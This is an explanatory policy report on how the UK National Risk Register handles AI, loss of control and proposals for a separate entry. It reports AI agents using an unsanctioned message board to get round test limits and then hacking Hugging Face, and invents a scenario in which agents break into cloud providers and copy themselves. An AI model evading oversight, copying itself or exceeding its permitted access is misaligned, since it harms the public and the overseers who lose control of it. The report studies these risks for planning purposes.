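A diagram links AI to five other chronic risks: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the dominance of large technology companies and harm to vulnerable people. It also links AI to two acute risks, because AI could help people carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks or design biological weapons. Both involve a human attacker using AI as a tool, and the diagram does not link AI to any accident in which an AI system itself causes the emergency.

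The chapter does not mention loss of control either. The closest it comes is a remark that AI may be "outpacing safety measures". In a briefing for a debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library distinguished active loss of control, where an AI system undermines the people overseeing it, from a passive kind, where people gradually stop exercising proper oversight because they trust the system too much, can't follow its decisions or face pressure from competitors to automate. The passive kind builds up slowly, so it would fit an analysis of chronic risks even if the active kind were left out for being sudden. The government's own scientists had described something very like the passive kind in 2023, which they called overreliance.

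## AI in the 2025 and 2026 registers, and the dispute over a separate entry

Little of this work reached the National Risk Register. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition*, published in January 2025, repeated the 2023 paragraph that called AI a risk the government was examining, with both chronic and acute implications. It dropped the separate AI entry and gave AI one line in a table of 26 chronic risks. Planners lost little when the entry was dropped, because the repeated paragraph included the two harms the government had named in 2023, disinformation and lost competitiveness. The entry was mostly about policy, and the government had by then kept the two promises in it, the summit and the central risk function. Repeating the 2023 paragraph is harder to defend, because officials had since written five scenarios for frontier AI and put percentages on some kinds of misuse,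 and the register's paragraph included none of this.

It was the first edition since the government moved the NSRA to rolling updates, but the next public version did not come out until 18 months later.

### The July 2026 edition

The UK government published the *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026, along with a short guide for new readers. The register lists 95 risks, up from 89 in 2023. Of these, 87 are standalone risks and eight are linked scenarios, which seem to be variants of the same risk, such as the three kinds of flooding. Darren Jones, who had complained in 2023 that the register "barely mentioned" AI, presented the government's resilience plans to Parliament on the day it was published, as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister.

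The Cabinet Office's launch press release, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), announced seven new risks. The UK government also described seven in the guide, but the two lists don't match.

| New risk | Described in the guide | Named in the press release |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | yes | yes |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | yes | yes |
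| Digital resilience failure | yes | yes |
| Interference in the democratic process | yes | yes |
| Cyber attack on police systems | no | yes |
| Disruption to data infrastructure | yes | no |
| Disruption to the criminal justice system | yes | no |
| Accidental damage to the gas transmission network | yes | no |

That makes eight risks. The government may have counted the two data infrastructure risks as one, or treated one of the eight as a revision of an older entry. Seven fits the totals better, because 89 risks plus seven, minus the Russian gas risk that the government removed, makes 95 if nothing else changed after 2023. None of the eight is a loss-of-control scenario, and the government still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk.

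Ministers nevertheless linked the new entries to AI. The Cabinet Office announced the three cyber attack entries "amid a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence". The government explained in the guide that AI can automate the launch of cyber attacks, making them faster and letting less skilled people carry them out. It also listed digital resilience failure under "technology and AI", but based that risk on the global IT outage of July 2024, which resulted from a faulty software update.

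Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* does not mention AI as a cause in the scenarios it summarises. In one, an attacker steals data from shared data centres, and recovery takes days to weeks. In another, malware leaves a water company unable to see or control its systems, and the disruption lasts months. The magazine reports a 5–25% likelihood and a "moderate" impact for all three cyber attacks. These scores are probably group averages rather than separate judgements, because the public matrix shows cyber attacks as a single dot at exactly that position.

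The entry on democratic interference covers attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of candidates and voters, leaks of hacked material and "deterioration of the online information space". Disinformation was one of the two AI harms the government named in 2023, so part of what it then listed under AI now falls under a separate acute entry.

At every update, risk owners must now give evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events". This change in procedure may matter more than any of the new entries. It largely meets CLTR's 2023 complaint, in which every example involved AI making a known danger worse. The owner of the water risk, for instance, has to consider whether AI makes an attack on a water company more likely. But the requirement applies only to risks that already have an owner and a scenario, so no owner would have to assess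 a new kind of emergency caused by an AI system.

### The request for a loss-of-control scenario

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, had raised that gap in February 2026, when he asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis, the minister who replied, did not say whether it would. He said that the government kept all risks in the register under review, that the 2025 edition and the Chronic Risks Analysis covered AI as a chronic risk, and that DSIT's internal AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios.

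The first part of that answer was a stock line, so it does not show that officials were considering Mohamed's suggestion. Oppong-Asare (2024), in *National Security*, had used the same wording fifteen months earlier to answer a question about when the register would come out. The second part did not address the question, because the Chronic Risks Analysis leaves out loss of control. Only the AI risk register covers loss of control, and that register is not public.

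DSIT was also asked how government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. Narayan replied in March that many experts took the possibility seriously, and described research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people give them. Narayan did not name a coordinating body or plan.

The classified NSRA could contain a loss-of-control scenario, since the government acknowledges leaving some highly sensitive areas out of the public register. Jarvis's answer makes this less likely, because the minister cited a different document as evidence that the government was dealing with the subject.

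Berry (2026), in *Calling for changes to the national risk register*, reported that four MPs had also asked that spring, as Mohamed had, for a change to the register. They wanted it to include risks from Britain's lack of digital sovereignty, or control over the technology it depends on. None of the July additions has that title either.

### The autumn of 2026

In July, within weeks of the new edition, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to get around the limits of a test, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the incident in the committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what assessment the government had made of it and whether the reporting requirements for such incidents were adequate.

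Three days later, Narayan made a statement to Parliament on this and similar incidents, warning of "a significant risk to public safety and national security" if AI capabilities outpaced the means of controlling them. The minister believed existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, which suggests that prevention is feasible. But the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards, so an assessor can't assume that meeting the standards makes an organisation safe.

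The government had already committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build the ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In October, Narayan told Parliament that officials were drawing up plans for how government should respond when agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Ministers were also considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, could cover loss of control and near-miss reporting.

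On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He also ordered a review of every department's cyber defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though investigators had not finished examining it. The attack fits the approach of the July register, in which AI makes a listed danger worse, but a system that improves itself beyond human control does not fit that approach.

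Neither Narayan nor Burnham announced a change to the register in these statements, so the July edition remains current. The government is therefore writing an emergency plan for a kind of event that the public register does not include.

### The arguments for and against an entry

The register lists AI as a chronic risk, but some of the harm it could do would be sudden. The Cabinet Office wrote in October that a major incident involving AI agents "could play out quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Such an incident would meet the register's definition of an acute risk.

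The way the register works provides a second argument for a separate entry, though Mohamed did not make it in his question and ministers did not address it. An entry would oblige a named department to write a scenario, have experts challenge it and list the capabilities that a response needs. Hospitals and local resilience forums could then rehearse the scenario. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026, offers some support for openness. The committee told the government to "stop being squeamish" about describing threats to the public, although it meant threats in general.

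One argument against a separate entry is that the evidence is too thin to score the risk. The House of Lords Library wrote that experts had identified theoretical pathways to loss of control but that its likelihood and impact were uncertain. This uncertainty is a reason for wide error bars more than for leaving the risk out. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended using scenarios to explore uncertainty, and the government has accepted a great deal of uncertainty about other risks. Officials plotted digital resilience failure as a point on the risk matrix even though, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, its likelihood ranges from 1% to more than 25% and its impact from moderate to catastrophic.

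The government's argument that it plans for common consequences, whatever the cause, also counts against a separate entry. But officials don't apply this principle strictly. In the 2026 edition, they added an entry for a cyber attack on water infrastructure, although there was already one for its failure. Data infrastructure also has separate entries for attacks and disruption. The principle works less well when several systems fail together. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee called current plans largely out of date because they deal with single emergencies rather than ones that happen at once or trigger each other. An AI agent that spread between networks could cause several emergencies of this kind.

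Jarvis's reply to Mohamed amounts to a third objection, that other documents already cover AI. This is a fair answer to the worry that Whitehall is neglecting AI risk. It does not help hospitals or councils, which can read the Chronic Risks Analysis but not the AI risk register.

An AI scenario could also go out of date before the next edition, a practical objection that ministers have not raised in these exchanges. Narayan reported that the length of cyber task that frontier models can reliably complete was doubling every five months. At that pace, it would grow about twelvefold in the 18 months between editions. Rolling updates solve this for officials who can see the NSRA, but a public entry would need revising more often than the rest of the register.

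One of the government's tests for adding a scenario is whether it would need a different response. In February 2026 an official could have argued that an AI emergency would need the same response as any large cyber attack. That argument became much harder to make in October, when the Cabinet Office wrote that responding to a major incident involving AI agents would require "new expertise and capabilities".

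### Scoring a loss-of-control scenario

Whether officials could score such an entry depends on the scenario. The government has not published one for emergency planners, so this example is invented, though it closely resembles the summer's incidents. A software company leaves several hundred AI agents to fix faults in its products. One task is impossible, and while looking for a way around it, the agents break into machines at two cloud providers and copy themselves there. Hospital booking systems and some card payments fail for four days while engineers search for the copies.

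Nobody in this scenario intends harm, so it counts as an accident, and the risk owner would assess it over five years. If a criminal had released the same agents, it would count as a malicious risk, and the owner would assess it over two years. If the yearly chance were 0.3% in both cases, the accident would have a 1.5% chance over five years and score 3 for likelihood, while the attack would have a 0.6% chance over two years and score 2.

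The rules are least clear about an AI system that works against its overseers without anyone intending it to. This would presumably count as an accident, and so be assessed over five years. But the government assesses attacks over two years because malicious threats "can change much more quickly", and that reason applies to AI agents whether or not anyone means harm. An assessor could reasonably publish both assessments, since two years is probably the more realistic period for a forecast and five years is more useful to someone who has to build defences.

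The lack of data is a bigger problem than the choice of period. Several agents exceeded their instructions in a single summer, so the chance of that happening again within two years is close to 100%. The owner needs to know the chance that such an incident turns into a national emergency, and a handful of cases is too few to estimate it. If there had been five independent escapes and no emergency, an assessor using the usual 95% confidence level could still not rule out a 45% chance that the next escape would cause one. The real incidents also happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, so they are a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary companies.

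Small differences in judgement would then move the score a long way. Take 20 serious escapes a year, or 100 over five years:

- if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an emergency, the five-year chance is 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%, a score of 4
- if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the five-year chance is just under 1%, a score of 2

Reports of near misses would narrow this range, because they would show how often agents escape and what stops them. Ministers are only considering whether to introduce such reporting. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The first gap on the list was the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Departments would also need a common definition of loss of control, or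 they would count different things.

Until there are better records, assessors could adapt the method for attacks, which combines intent, capability and vulnerability. The AI Security Institute already studies close equivalents of capability and intent. Narayan explained in March that it examines whether models have the capabilities to evade human control and how prone they are to act against their instructions. This propensity would replace intent in the method. Officials would have to convert the institute's test results into a percentage, as they already do with intelligence about terrorists when they score a terrorist attack.

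Impact is easier to score. The invented scenario resembles digital resilience failure, which scores 4 for impact on the 2026 matrix, although a four-day failure of booking systems and some payments might score only 3. A catastrophe that threatened human existence would probably not be chosen as the reasonable worst case, because the method excludes highly unlikely variations. If it were chosen, it would score 5, the same as a pandemic. The score would therefore be of little use to people who worry mainly about extinction.

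The list of response capabilities would be more informative. It would have to include people who can trace copies of an agent across several companies' machines, a way to reach the developer within minutes, and someone with the authority to shut the system down. That authority may not exist. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps, including a lack of powers to restrict or halt the deployment of an AI model.
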